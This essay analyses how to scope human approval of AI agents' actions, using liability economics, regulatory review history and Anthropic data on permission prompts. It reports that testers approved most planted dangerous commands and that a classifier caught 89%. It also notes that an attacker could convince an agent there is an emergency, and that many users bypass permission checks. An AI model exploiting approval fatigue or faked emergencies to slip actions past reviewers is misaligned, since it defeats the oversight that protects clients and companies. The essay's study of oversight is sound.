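Suppose a small firm runs an agent that could do $100,000 of damage to a client's records, and that spending $x$ thousand dollars on care makes the chance of an accident $1/(2+x)$. The best amount for society is $8,000, which reduces the chance to 10%. If the firm has only $25,000 and is certain to be sued after an accident, it will spend $3,000 and leave the chance at 20%. If it instead expects to be sued after only 36% of accidents, it will spend $1,000 and leave the chance at 33%.

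The gap between the harm a party can cause and its assets is called the judgment-proof problem, which Shavell discusses in a later survey of accident law. Shavell notes in the 1983 model that even a large company's potential for harm is often great compared with its assets. AI agents make the problem worse for small firms in particular, because a business with few assets can give an agent access to a client's entire customer database or bank account.

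People tend not to sue when a harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many victims. If an agent leaks 50,000 home addresses, each victim may lose too little to justify hiring a lawyer, and many will never learn where the leak came from.

Prior regulation has its own weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator can't see how much harm each party might do, so it has to set one standard for all of them. In the same example, suppose half the firms could cause $100,000 of harm and the other half $36,000. The ideal spending on care would be $8,000 for the first group and $4,000 for the second, but the best single standard is about $6,200. The safer firms would spend too much on care and the riskier ones too little.

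Shavell finds that society usually does best by using both regulation and liability. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier firms to do more than the minimum. When victims are very unlikely to sue or firms have very few assets, liability adds nothing to regulation. When firms can pay in full and are certain to be sued, liability alone is best.

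This supports a narrow regime if it covers only actions for which compensation is likely to fail. A duplicate charge to a customer is easy to trace and refund, so a company can let the agent proceed and pay for its mistakes. Publishing a client's passwords could do more harm than the company is worth, so someone should review that action first. This conclusion is an inference from Shavell's model, because his regulator sets one standard of care for an activity and does not choose which individual actions to review.

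The model also includes a case where the regulator knows something about the risk that the parties don't. Parties who underestimate the danger take even less care than their limited assets alone would lead them to. A small business that buys an agent is in this position when the developer knows how often the agent makes mistakes and the business doesn't. Liability works badly here because the threat of paying for an accident has little effect on someone who doesn't expect one.

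Relying on liability for everything else can also discourage innovation, because firms that aren't sure what they might have to pay for may stop developing useful products. Gans (2024) cites a study by Galasso and Luo that found patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. A regulator that exempts ordinary actions from review therefore still has to make clear who pays when one goes wrong.

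Money also cannot replace some losses, however rich the wrongdoer. Sunstein treats this as a second meaning of irreversibility, separate from option value. When people call the extinction of a species irreversible, they partly mean that they have lost something unique, which they do not value in the way they value money. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) extends the discussion to public health and medical practice. For an AI agent, comparable losses include a death after a wrong drug dose or the exposure of someone's psychiatric history. A scope rule based on dollar amounts would miss the exposure. Sunstein concedes that this meaning of irreversibility does not lead to any particular policy, so someone has to decide which losses the rule should cover.

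### "Serious or irreversible damage"

Environmental law used both permanence and size as criteria long before AI regimes did. The best-known version of the precautionary principle, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, applies "where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage". Governments may not then use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone measures against the damage. The United Nations climate convention and a San Francisco city ordinance use similar words.

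The Rio Declaration's precautionary principle covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage", so either seriousness or irreversibility is enough to trigger it, as in a regime that covers irreversible or high-impact actions. The principle is otherwise fairly modest. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures, but it does not say that an uncertain risk justifies every possible precaution.

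The US National Environmental Policy Act works more like an approval gate. Before a federal agency builds a road through wild land or licenses a nuclear plant, it must write a statement of the environmental effects that includes "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources". Sunstein reports that courts have insisted that the agency prepare the statement before it makes those commitments. The purpose is to make officials consider the damage while they can still change their minds.

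Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, gives different reasons for the two triggers. He justifies precaution against irreversible harm by its option value, describing it as buying an "option" to prevent the harm later. His reasons for precaution against catastrophic harm have more to do with how people make decisions. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is, even when its probability is small. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. The probabilities may also be unknown.

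Those reasons apply whether or not anyone can undo the harm, so they help explain why a regime should also cover some reversible actions. Another reason is the harm done before an action is reversed, such as the appointments that patients miss while a hospital's booking system is down. In the rule $p \times \min(c, L) > b$, a company should count such losses as part of $c$, the cost of undoing the action.

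### Objections to irreversibility as a test

Sunstein himself raises the objection that every action is irreversible. Someone who plays tennis instead of working this afternoon cannot get the afternoon back, and a couple who divorce have still been married. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends on how one describes it, and under a narrow enough description, every act does. An agent that renames a file and then restores the old name cannot recover the computing time it used.

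Sunstein replies that people who worry about irreversibility specifically mean large changes for the worse that are permanent or nearly so. He also suggests asking how much a change would cost to reverse instead of whether it can be reversed, since people can often restore damaged land and even lost forests if they spend enough. A scope rule can also use the cost of reversal. Applying the $5,000 changeover in the database example only requires someone to estimate what it would cost to reverse the deletion, not to decide whether it is "really" irreversible.

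A stronger objection is that permanence alone is a poor reason for review. Sunstein notes that losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but nobody needs a special principle to protect wisdom teeth. In his view, irreversibility makes a serious harm worse but does little to a trivial one. US courts similarly require harm to be serious as well as irreparable before they will halt a project ahead of trial.

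The database example shows the same thing if all its amounts are a thousand times smaller. Waiting is still better than deleting now, but the advantage falls from $2,800 to $2.80, less than the cost of a few minutes of an engineer's time. This is a good reason to govern irreversible actions only above a minimum size, like the lower of the two harm thresholds described earlier. The minimum has to account for repetition, though, because an agent can send the same slightly wrong email 10,000 times.

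The hardest objection to answer is that delay can also do permanent damage. Sunstein writes that if a government delays drilling for oil in Alaska by five years, people permanently lose the use of the oil during that time. Precautions can also create new irreversible risks. A country that burns less coal to protect the climate may build more nuclear plants, which have their own dangers, so the principle can forbid the same measures it requires.

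The costs of precaution can also be permanent. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, Pindyck (1990) points out that most business investment is largely irreversible, because firms can't recover the money, and that they can often delay investing while they learn more. A government that builds a large licensing system for AI is making this kind of investment. If it doesn't yet know whether the system is needed, option value is a reason to wait. This argument is weaker against a company's approval list, which an engineer can change in an afternoon.

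For agents, the problem of delay is clearest in emergencies. Suppose a security agent detects at 3 a.m. that an attacker is copying customer records, and proposes disconnecting the server. Disconnecting it would take the company's online shop down for hours, so a rule covering high-impact actions would hold the command for approval, and the attacker would have the records by the time the approver woke up.

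Sunstein's answer is that the decision depends on the likelihood and size of the losses on each side. Here $b$, the cost of waiting, is enormous, while the cost of undoing the action is only some lost sales, so the agent should disconnect the server immediately. Wiping the disks is different, because it would destroy evidence and possibly the only copy of recent orders, and a disconnected server can safely wait until morning. The company could therefore authorise certain reversible emergency measures in advance and keep the gate for irreversible ones. The list should be short, because an attacker who convinces the agent there is an emergency could use it to shut down the shop.

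A gate that holds an action is a form of precaution when doing nothing keeps options open, as it usually does with a payment or a deletion. The same gate makes things worse when doing nothing causes permanent harm, as in the attack on the server. Climate change presents a similar problem, since greenhouse gases keep accumulating if governments do nothing, and preserving their options may require early and expensive action.

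### How fast to adopt a new technology

The argument from learning can apply to the spread of AI as a whole. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy with many sectors in which a new technology raises productivity but may also cause harm through misuse. Society doesn't know how large the risks are, but it learns more over time. Gans describes the result as a precautionary motive for delaying adoption.

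In the model, the best adoption path for society is gradual and usually convex, slow at first and faster later. Firms that bear only part of the damage do not follow this path on their own, which is the same problem Shavell identified with accidents. *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty* similarly argues that precaution in general is unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy.

The published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies* also shows that if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly. The much simpler database example has a similar result. Doubling the later gain and loss, to $20,000 and $24,000, doubles the value of the engineers' information from $4,800 to $9,600. The cost of waiting a month is still $2,000, so the case for waiting is stronger.

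The paper finds that a rule treating all sectors alike is helpful but generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that the economists tentatively favour slower deployment and suggest that a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors might work best. Sector restrictions resemble a narrow regime because they put the strictest limits on the uses that could do the most damage. But the tax would also slow ordinary uses, whereas a regime limited to irreversible or high-impact actions would let them spread as fast as companies liked.

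## Does a narrower scope make review more effective?

In the database example, waiting for the engineers made sense only if they were right more than about 74% of the time. The case for a narrow regime likewise depends on how well people review the actions that reach them. The evidence that someone with eight decisions a day will make better ones than someone with 1,000 is less clear than one might expect. The most relevant studies come from a government office and two hospitals.

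### How many actions are irreversible?

Eight of the accounts agent's 1,000 daily actions, or 0.8%, are irreversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found the same share in a random sample of 998,481 real tool calls from the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on its Claude models. Claude judged each call, classing actions such as sending an email to a customer as irreversible.

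If the share were this small everywhere, a company could review every irreversible action and leave more than 99% of its agents' work alone. But the sample covers only one provider's customers over a few months in late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules also kept the researchers from reading the underlying data, so they relied on Claude's labels and validated them against internal data where they could. Small labelling errors matter when the share is this low. If just 1% of the calls Claude labelled reversible were actually irreversible, the true share would be about 1.8%, more than double the measured one.

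The researchers could not link separate requests into one session or see what a customer's own software did next. They therefore could not tell whether an email that looked final had gone to a test mailbox, or whether a harmless-looking draft had gone straight to a customer. The group of calls with the highest average risk score involved planting code to steal access keys, and Anthropic believes that many such calls were security evaluations.

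Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where an agent may edit the same files dozens of times in one task. Sampling by tool call gives such long tasks extra weight. If every irreversible call came from outside software engineering, about 1.6% of the calls there would be irreversible. The share could be much higher at a particular business. For example, if a customer service agent reads three records and sends one reply, a quarter of its calls are irreversible.

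The 0.8% figure also leaves out high-impact but reversible actions, which a narrow regime would cover. Claude scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and the researchers reported averages for groups of similar calls. Deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4. These averages don't show how many individual calls would pass a threshold for serious harm.

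Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels classify about 21% of tools as irreversible. The two figures can both be right, because agents read and edit much more often than they send or delete. An approval gate's workload depends on the number of calls, so a company should count the calls in its own logs before deciding how many approvers it needs.

### What two hours of attention can buy

Suppose the approver in the accounts department has 120 minutes a day for review. That is 7.2 seconds per action if the approver reviews all 1,000, and 15 minutes per action if they review only the eight irreversible ones.

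Suppose also that the chance of spotting a dangerous action rises with the time $t$, in seconds, that the approver spends on it:

$$d(t) = 1 - e^{-t/60}$$

One minute of review gives a 63% chance of catching a problem, and each further minute gives the same chance of catching a problem missed so far. The chance is about 11% at 7.2 seconds and nearly 100% at 15 minutes.

Let $s$ be the share of preventable harm that comes from the covered set, where "preventable" means that a perfect reviewer would have stopped it. Reviewing everything prevents about 11% of this harm. Reviewing only the covered set prevents nearly all of $s$ and none of the rest. Narrow review therefore prevents more harm when

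$$s \times d(900) > d(7.2), \quad \text{or} \quad s > 0.11$$

This assumes that the scope rule identifies every action it should cover. If it missed 17% of the harm in that set, the condition would become $0.83s > 0.113$, and the break-even would rise to about 14%. The 17% is the share of overstepping actions that Claude Code's automated check let through in the test described earlier. It is only a stand-in, because that check does a different job.

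The accounts agent would probably pass easily, because its payments, outside messages and permanent deletions must account for more than a seventh of the harm it could do. An agent whose main danger is a small but steady number of wrong ledger entries might not pass.

The detection curve and the 60-second figure in it are assumptions. The result changes a lot if dangerous actions are easier or harder to spot.

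| Seconds in the formula | Detection at 7.2 seconds | Detection at 15 minutes | Break-even | Break-even if the scope rule misses 17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (easy to spot) | 51% | nearly 100% | 51% | 62% |
| 60 | 11% | nearly 100% | 11% | 14% |
| 300 (hard to spot) | 2.4% | 95% | 2.5% | 3% |

Reviewing every action is a serious alternative to a narrower scope when approvers can judge actions at a glance. They can do so for a command that plainly erases a disk, but for a payment to a supplier whose bank details changed last week, they have to look something up.

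The break-even stays at 11% even if some dangerous actions look fine however long the approver studies them and detection levels off at 50%, because this limit halves both sides of the comparison.

The model puts full review at a disadvantage by assuming that the approver spends as long reviewing the opening of a file as reviewing a payment. A sensible approver would skim the ordinary actions. If she spent two seconds on each of the 992, she would use 33 minutes and have almost 11 minutes for each of the other eight. She would catch nearly everything in the covered set and about 3% of the dangerous actions outside it, so she would do slightly better than under the narrow regime. On this view, a scope rule is useful because it does the sorting that people do badly or get tired of doing.

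Under this model, eight actions may also be too few. In the same two hours, the approver could review 40 actions for three minutes each and catch 95% of the dangerous ones. That would prevent more harm than reviewing eight if the extra 32 actions hold more than about 5% as much preventable harm as the original eight. With 120 actions at one minute each, the approver would catch 63%. A company with time to spare should therefore add the next most dangerous actions to the list, at least until reviewing them starts to harm its review of the worst ones.

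### Testing reviewers with planted commands

In an experiment that Anthropic reported in August 2026, most testers approved an obviously dangerous command. Reviewers who sorted their queues as well as the skimming approver would rarely do so. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what it described as a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving the command did not run anything harmful.

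The testers caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and allowed six that they caught.

The results are a reason for caution about relying on people to catch what auto mode misses. Auto mode let 116 commands through, and the testers had caught six of them, or about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

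Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which is the closest the experiment comes to comparing a short queue with a long one. The drop fits the idea of approval fatigue, but people who rush through prompts reach 50 sooner, so the later group may have been less careful from the start.

With these rates, the break-even is less favorable to narrow review. If reviewers detect 5% of dangerous commands in a long queue and 17% in a short one, narrow review prevents more harm only when the covered set holds more than about 29% of the harm, or 35% if the scope rule misses 17%. Even with the short queue, reviewers miss five out of six dangerous commands, so cutting the number of prompts is not enough if they still spend only a few seconds on each.

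A second comparison in the same post is more encouraging. Claude Code's users reject 3% of requests to approve an individual action but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. Plans are less routine and contain more information about what will happen, which may be why people read them. Neither figure is a detection rate, though. Users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and most individual requests are harmless and deserve approval.

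The testers probably did worse than people would at work, since they weren't protecting their own code and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default in a product it sells. The main comparison is between an automated reviewer and a human one, not between a person with eight prompts and one with 1,000, so it supports automated review much more directly than it supports a narrow scope.

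Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model did the grading. Users chose their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves. Because the figures cover only flagged sessions, they don't measure how common such harm is overall.

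The February study gives limited evidence of what people do with the attention they save. Experienced users of Claude Code, who more often let it run without individual approvals, interrupt it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until Claude stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action. Yet the users who interrupted were mostly watching whether the work was going well. Their most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

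### When the White House narrowed its review of regulations

The US government once cut a review queue by about three quarters and kept records from before and after the change. Since 1981 the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a small office serving the president, has reviewed draft federal regulations before agencies publish them. At first it reviewed nearly all of them, apart from those of independent commissions. In September 1993 President Clinton limited its reviews to "significant" regulations. These include any with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more. They also include regulations that could materially harm the environment or public health, conflict with another agency's work or raise new legal issues, and these criteria require considerable judgement.

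The Office of Management and Budget's *Report on Executive Order No. 12866, Regulatory Planning and Review* (1994) explains that OIRA would concentrate its limited resources on the most important regulations, which is also the purpose of a narrow regime for AI agents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*, the number of reviews fell from between 2,000 and 3,000 a year to between 500 and 700.

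The share of reviewed regulations that changed during review then rose from 37% in 1994 to 79% in 2010. *Regulatory Review* (1989), a fact sheet from Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives much lower figures for earlier years.

| Period | Regulations reviewed | Share changed | What counted as a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1981 to May 1989 | Nearly all | 16.4% | A change that OIRA suggested |
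| 1988 | Nearly all | 21.9% | A change that OIRA suggested |
| 1994 | Significant ones | 37.3% | Any change, whoever suggested it |
| 2000 | Significant ones | 60.4% | Any change, whoever suggested it |
| 2010 | Significant ones | 78.7% | Any change, whoever suggested it |

Reviewers changed a much larger share of cases after the scope narrowed, but the narrowing can't easily explain the whole rise. The scope stayed roughly the same after 1993, while the share kept rising for another 16 years. Only the increase from about 20% to 37% coincided with the narrowing, and the definition of a change became broader at the same time.

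Dropping easy cases would also raise the share of regulations that reviewers change, even if review didn't improve. OIRA's reviewers changed about 517 of the 2,362 regulations they saw in 1988. If all 517 had been significant and the office had reviewed only 700 regulations, the same changes would have given it a rate of 74%. The mix of cases mattered, since the office changed 47% of the Labor Department's regulations that year but only 9% of the Interior Department's.

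The number of changed regulations seems to have fallen at first. Agencies sent OIRA 578 regulations in the first six months of the new system, including many non-significant ones they no longer had to send. If they had kept up that pace all year, a 37% change rate would have meant about 430 changed regulations, fewer than in 1988. Either some of the earlier changes were to regulations that later escaped review, or the reviewers had become less demanding. OIRA's leadership described its relations with agencies in the Clinton years as "collegial", which fits the second explanation.

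Changes of administration also affected the figures. In 2001 the share of changed regulations dropped to 46%, largely because agencies withdrew 22% of their drafts after the new Bush administration told them to hold back pending regulations. Later that year a new head of OIRA began calling the office a gatekeeper and returned 21 drafts in eight months, compared with seven in the previous seven years.

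Staffing figures better support the idea that each case got more attention. OIRA had 56 staff in June 1989 and reviewed 2,220 regulations that year, or about 40 per person. By 2002 it had 55 positions and had completed 642 reviews in a year, or about 12 per person. OIRA estimated that its other large job, paperwork control, took 75% to 80% of its effort in 1989. That would leave the equivalent of 11 to 14 people to review regulations, or little more than a day of one person's time for each, although the two jobs overlapped.

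Reviews also became longer. In 1989 a review took about 27 days on average for ordinary regulations and 50 to 60 for major ones. Reviews now take roughly two and a half months, according to *A note on rule reviews at OMB* from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that campaigns for less regulation. Drafts spend some of that time waiting, so the length of a review overstates how much attention a draft gets.

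OIRA was already setting priorities before 1993. The *Executive Order No. 12291 Annual Report for 1991* notes that the office gave "special attention" to major regulations, which made up less than 6% of the 2,523 it reviewed that year. So reviewers were already skimming the ordinary rules, like the approver who spends two seconds on each ordinary action. Formally dropping those rules would have freed less time than one would expect from the fall in the number of reviews.

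### What counts as a better review?

A regulation can change during review without improving. GAO's *Rulemaking* (2003) examined the files on 85 regulations from nine health, safety and environmental agencies. OIRA had returned some of these regulations, and the agencies had changed or withdrawn the others. The report concluded that OIRA had significantly affected 25 of the 85. Of the 71 that OIRA's database listed as changed, OIRA had suggested significant changes to only 17. For another 20, it had suggested only minor edits, such as spelling corrections, or nothing at all.

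Even the significant changes were not clearly improvements. At OIRA's suggestion, the Environmental Protection Agency removed manganese from a list of hazardous substances after steel and chemical companies had lobbied OIRA for the change. The auditors could not tell whether the lobbying had influenced the advice. Whether the removal corrected a mistake or introduced one depends on whether one thinks manganese belonged on the list. The same problem would arise if a company judged its approvers by how many of an agent's actions they rejected.

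The records also don't capture some of the office's influence. Its staff often discussed drafts with agencies before formal submission, and the Congressional Research Service reports that this became more common after 1993. Some agencies left out provisions they expected the office to oppose. Better review could therefore result in fewer recorded changes, because agencies had already fixed their drafts.

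The auditors found that OIRA was only slightly more likely to significantly affect the regulations with the largest economic effects than other regulations. They had excluded regulations that passed review unchanged, which limits what can be inferred about all the regulations OIRA reviewed. Still, the finding suggests that an action's size may be a poor guide to whether a reviewer will find a problem with it. For the accounts agent, a $90,000 payment under a long-standing contract may need less study than a $900 payment to a new supplier.

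That is a reason to choose covered actions partly by how likely an error is. An error in a large payment could still lose more money, so a company might keep covering large payments and give the approver more time to review the new supplier.

### Who decides what is significant?

Under the 1993 system, agencies listed their planned regulations and marked the ones they considered significant. OIRA then had ten working days to disagree. In the first six months, it received lists covering 1,624 planned actions. OIRA and the agencies agreed that 1,047 were not significant and that 316 were. OIRA classified the other 261, or 16% of the total, as significant after the agencies had marked them as non-significant.

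Those 261 were 45% of all the actions that ended up in the significant group. If the agencies had made the final decision, nearly half of the actions meant to be covered would not have been reviewed. In the attention model, a scope rule that missed 45% of the relevant harm would raise the break-even from 11% to about 21%.

The Office of Management and Budget blamed this partly on the natural tendency of people who write regulations to avoid another layer of review, and of reviewers to want to see more. In some cases, agencies hadn't given OIRA enough information for it to agree that a regulation was minor. Disagreements became less common as agencies gained experience. OIRA wanted to see all 261, but the figures don't show that all of them deserved review.

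An agent, or the team that depends on it, has a similar reason to describe an action as ordinary. The American arrangement dealt with this by letting the reviewer skim a full list before studying a few items closely. An accounts department could do the same with types of action. Someone outside the team would read the list of the agent's tools and reclassify any that looked wrong, leaving the approver's two hours for reviewing payments.

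### Drug alerts sorted by severity

Hospital software offers a closer comparison, because doctors, like approvers, must respond to a prompt within seconds. It warns them when a new prescription could react badly with another drug the patient takes. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno et al., 2009) compared two teaching hospitals whose software used the same drug-interaction database.

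One hospital sorted its alerts into three tiers. The most severe alerts blocked the prescription until the doctor removed one of the conflicting drugs. Middle-tier alerts interrupted the doctor, who could continue after giving a reason. The mildest alerts appeared on the screen without interrupting. At the other hospital, every alert interrupted the doctor in the same way.

Doctors complied with all of the most severe alerts at the hospital that sorted alerts into tiers, compared with 34% at the other hospital. The software gave them no way to continue without complying, so the higher rate is not evidence of closer attention. The result shows that a stricter duty works when the list of cases is short and reliable enough that nobody needs an override.

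The middle-tier alerts are a better test because they worked in much the same way at both hospitals. Doctors complied with 29% of them at the hospital where the software sorted alerts and 10% at the other. This is roughly what we would expect if fewer trivial interruptions made doctors take the remaining alerts more seriously.

The researchers did not assign doctors to the two systems at random, so differences between the hospitals or their patients may explain part of the gap. Complying with a warning is also not always right, since the doctor may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. Still, this is the most direct comparison available of how people respond to similar prompts with and without many minor ones.

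### Do people miss dangers that are rare?

A shorter review queue might not help if almost everything in it is harmless, because people who rarely find anything tend to stop looking sooner. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one in a hundred did.

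An approval queue has the same problem, and whether narrowing helps depends on what it does to the share of dangerous cases. If the covered set contains a fraction $q$ of all actions and a fraction $h$ of the dangerous ones, then

$$\text{danger rate in the queue} = \frac{h}{q} \times \text{danger rate among all actions}$$

Narrowing raises the rate whenever $h$ is larger than $q$, which means whenever the scope rule does better than picking actions at random.

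Over a year of 250 working days, the accounts agent performs 250,000 actions, of which 2,000 are in the covered set. If 50 of all these actions are dangerous and 40 of those are in the covered set, an approver who reviewed everything would see one dangerous action in every 5,000. An approver who reviewed only the covered set would see one in every 50, or 100 times as often.

One danger in 50 actions is still rare. If approvers behaved like the volunteers, they would miss between 16%, the volunteers' rate when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30%, whereas detection in the attention model is near-perfect. A 30% miss rate would raise the break-even from 11% to about 16%, although an approver facing one danger in 5,000 actions would presumably also do worse than the model's 11%. Searching a picture also differs from checking an invoice, where the approver can follow a written procedure,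 such as phoning the supplier, which gives them a reason to keep looking after 49 harmless cases.

Adding an automated check can raise or lower the danger rate. Suppose a classifier catches 89% of the dangerous actions in the covered set, as auto mode did with the planted commands. If it blocks those and passes the rest to the approver, about four of the year's 40 dangerous actions will reach her, among nearly 2,000 harmless ones. She will see one every two or three months and will probably approve it.

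Suppose the classifier instead sends her only the actions it flags, and it wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless actions, the rate from Anthropic's earlier test. She would get about 36 dangerous actions and eight harmless ones in a year. She would have plenty of reason to look closely, but the four dangerous actions that the classifier missed would go ahead without anyone seeing them. These rates come from tests on coding agents, so an accounts department should expect different numbers.

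A company that wants a person to review every covered action can raise the share of bad cases by planting fake ones. The vendor in Anthropic's experiment did this by changing only the words on the screen, so a wrong answer did no damage. Five fake payments a month would raise the share of bad cases in the accounts queue from 2% to almost 5%. The company would also learn how many bad cases the approver misses, which it would otherwise have to guess.

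## What costs does a narrow scope avoid, and which does it add?

In the attention model, the accounts department had two hours a day for review, whatever the scope. A real company decides how many hours to pay for. Review also makes agents wait and approvers lose their place in other work, and people who tire of prompts switch them off. A narrow scope reduces both the hours the company pays for and these other problems, but someone then has to write the list of covered actions and keep it correct.

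### What reviewers' time costs

The time an approval takes depends on how much the reviewer has to read. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed 80 volunteers who each approved or refused 12 requests from an agent. The median decision took 16.3 seconds when the prompt gave only a short description of the action, and 38.6 seconds when it included the user's original instructions and a full log of earlier steps. People who saw the log also approved fewer dangerous requests.

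At these speeds, reviewing all 1,000 of the accounts agent's daily actions would take 4.5 to 10.7 hours. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists the options when requests exceed what reviewers can handle: slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

An agent's accuracy is a poor guide to how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%. Over 1,000 cases, that would be 96 extra reviews.

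Human oversight can also cost more than running the AI. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026) reports that for customer service agents in banking, token costs (the charges for text that a model reads and writes) "frequently" make up 20% to 25% of variable costs, and oversight makes up most of the rest. McKinsey doesn't explain how it calculated these shares. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an employee of the database company MongoDB, cites McKinsey but states oversight's share more definitely, as 70% to 75% of a banking agent's variable running costs.

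The percentages also leave out fixed costs, such as servers and the data scientists who maintain the agent. In another of McKinsey's examples, an agent that helps new customers open accounts costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year for 2,500 customers and $15,000 to $20,000 for twice as many, so the second 2,500 add about $5,000. If oversight is 70% to 75% of that increase, it costs roughly $3,600, which is about 24% to 36% of the total bill for the first 2,500.

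McKinsey expects experts to review only 10% to 20% of the runs in which an agent signs up a new bank customer. If human review's 70% to 75% share of variable costs is also based on reviewing about 15% of runs, reviewing every run would raise variable costs about fivefold.

### Waiting and interruptions

At 1,000 actions a day, the accounts agent has about 29 seconds for each. If the approver takes 15 seconds to notice each request and 16.3 to answer it, an agent that can't work while it waits will not finish the day's actions. Under the narrow regime, the same delays on eight actions total about four minutes.

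People also spend time waiting for agents. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times for CowPilot, a web agent that people can interrupt and correct. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93.1 seconds and the person for 23.9 seconds. Participants were neutral on whether they had finished faster than they would have alone.

If the approver has another job, each request also interrupts it. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarises decades of research in which people who had to suspend a task worked more slowly afterwards, made more errors and reported a higher workload, especially when the interruption came at a bad moment. According to *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026), research on interruptions treats "resumption lag", the time it takes to get back into a task, as the main drawback of leaving it.

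These studies don't measure how much time an approver loses to each approval request. If returning to interrupted work takes a minute, the approver would lose eight minutes a day with eight requests and more than an hour and a half with 100. The approver could lose less time by handling requests in two daily batches, but some payments would then wait half a day. With 1,000 requests a day, the approver would do little besides review them, so there would be little other work to interrupt.

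### When people switch review off

Many people who find permission prompts tiresome turn them off. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. (Shell commands are typed instructions that can change almost anything on a computer.) The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

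Many of the rules were extremely broad. Anthropic reports 5% for rules that allowed any shell command and another 43% for rules that had nearly the same effect in practice, such as allowing anything run through Python. It doesn't say clearly whether these are percentages of all users or only of those who had written rules.

The figures predate auto mode becoming the default, and they don't include people's reasons for turning the prompts off. A developer working on an isolated test machine may have had a good reason. But for everyone else, switching off a broad review also removes the few checks that mattered. If the accounts department bypassed a broad gate on a quarter of working days, about 310 of the year's 1,250 payments would go out unreviewed, while a narrow gate that staff left on would cover all 1,250.

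People would probably tolerate eight prompts more willingly than 1,000, but Anthropic's figures don't test this. A company can stop its staff from changing the settings, but it can't make them read the prompts.

Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify whether the comparison is with other users or with the same people before they switched.

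If the comparison is with other users, self-selection is a serious problem. Developers who adopted auto mode may already have written the most code or given agents the longest tasks. If they were already submitting 20% more changes, auto mode would account for a gain of only about 4%. A count of changes also doesn't measure their size or quality. Assigning the mode at random would give a much better estimate, and so might studying people whom the new default switched to auto mode.

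Even a true gain of 25% would not measure the benefit of narrow human review, because auto mode still checks most commands.

### What it costs to be "high-risk"

The EU AI Act has a similarly narrow scope, placing most of its duties on high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues note that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk, and that the EU has delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. Estimates of compliance costs are therefore forecasts.

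The European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the most detailed estimate. It puts the cost of the main requirements at €29,277 a year for a system worth €170,000, or about 17% of its value. Human oversight accounts for €7,764, most of which pays for a tenth of a data scientist's time. That is about 45 minutes per working day, which would be enough for eight careful approvals but far too little to check 1,000 actions.

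A quality management system (a company's documented procedures for building and checking its products) can cost far more. The study estimates that a company with 100 employees and no such system would pay €193,000 to €330,050 to set it up and have one product assessed, then €71,400 a year. A company upgrading an existing system would initially pay €117,750 to €174,800. These figures rely heavily on one Philips expert's experience with medical devices, though six of the 11 people who answered a workshop survey considered them the most realistic. The study assumes labour costs of €32 an hour, which most of the experts thought too low, and doesn't estimate the cost of reaching the market later.

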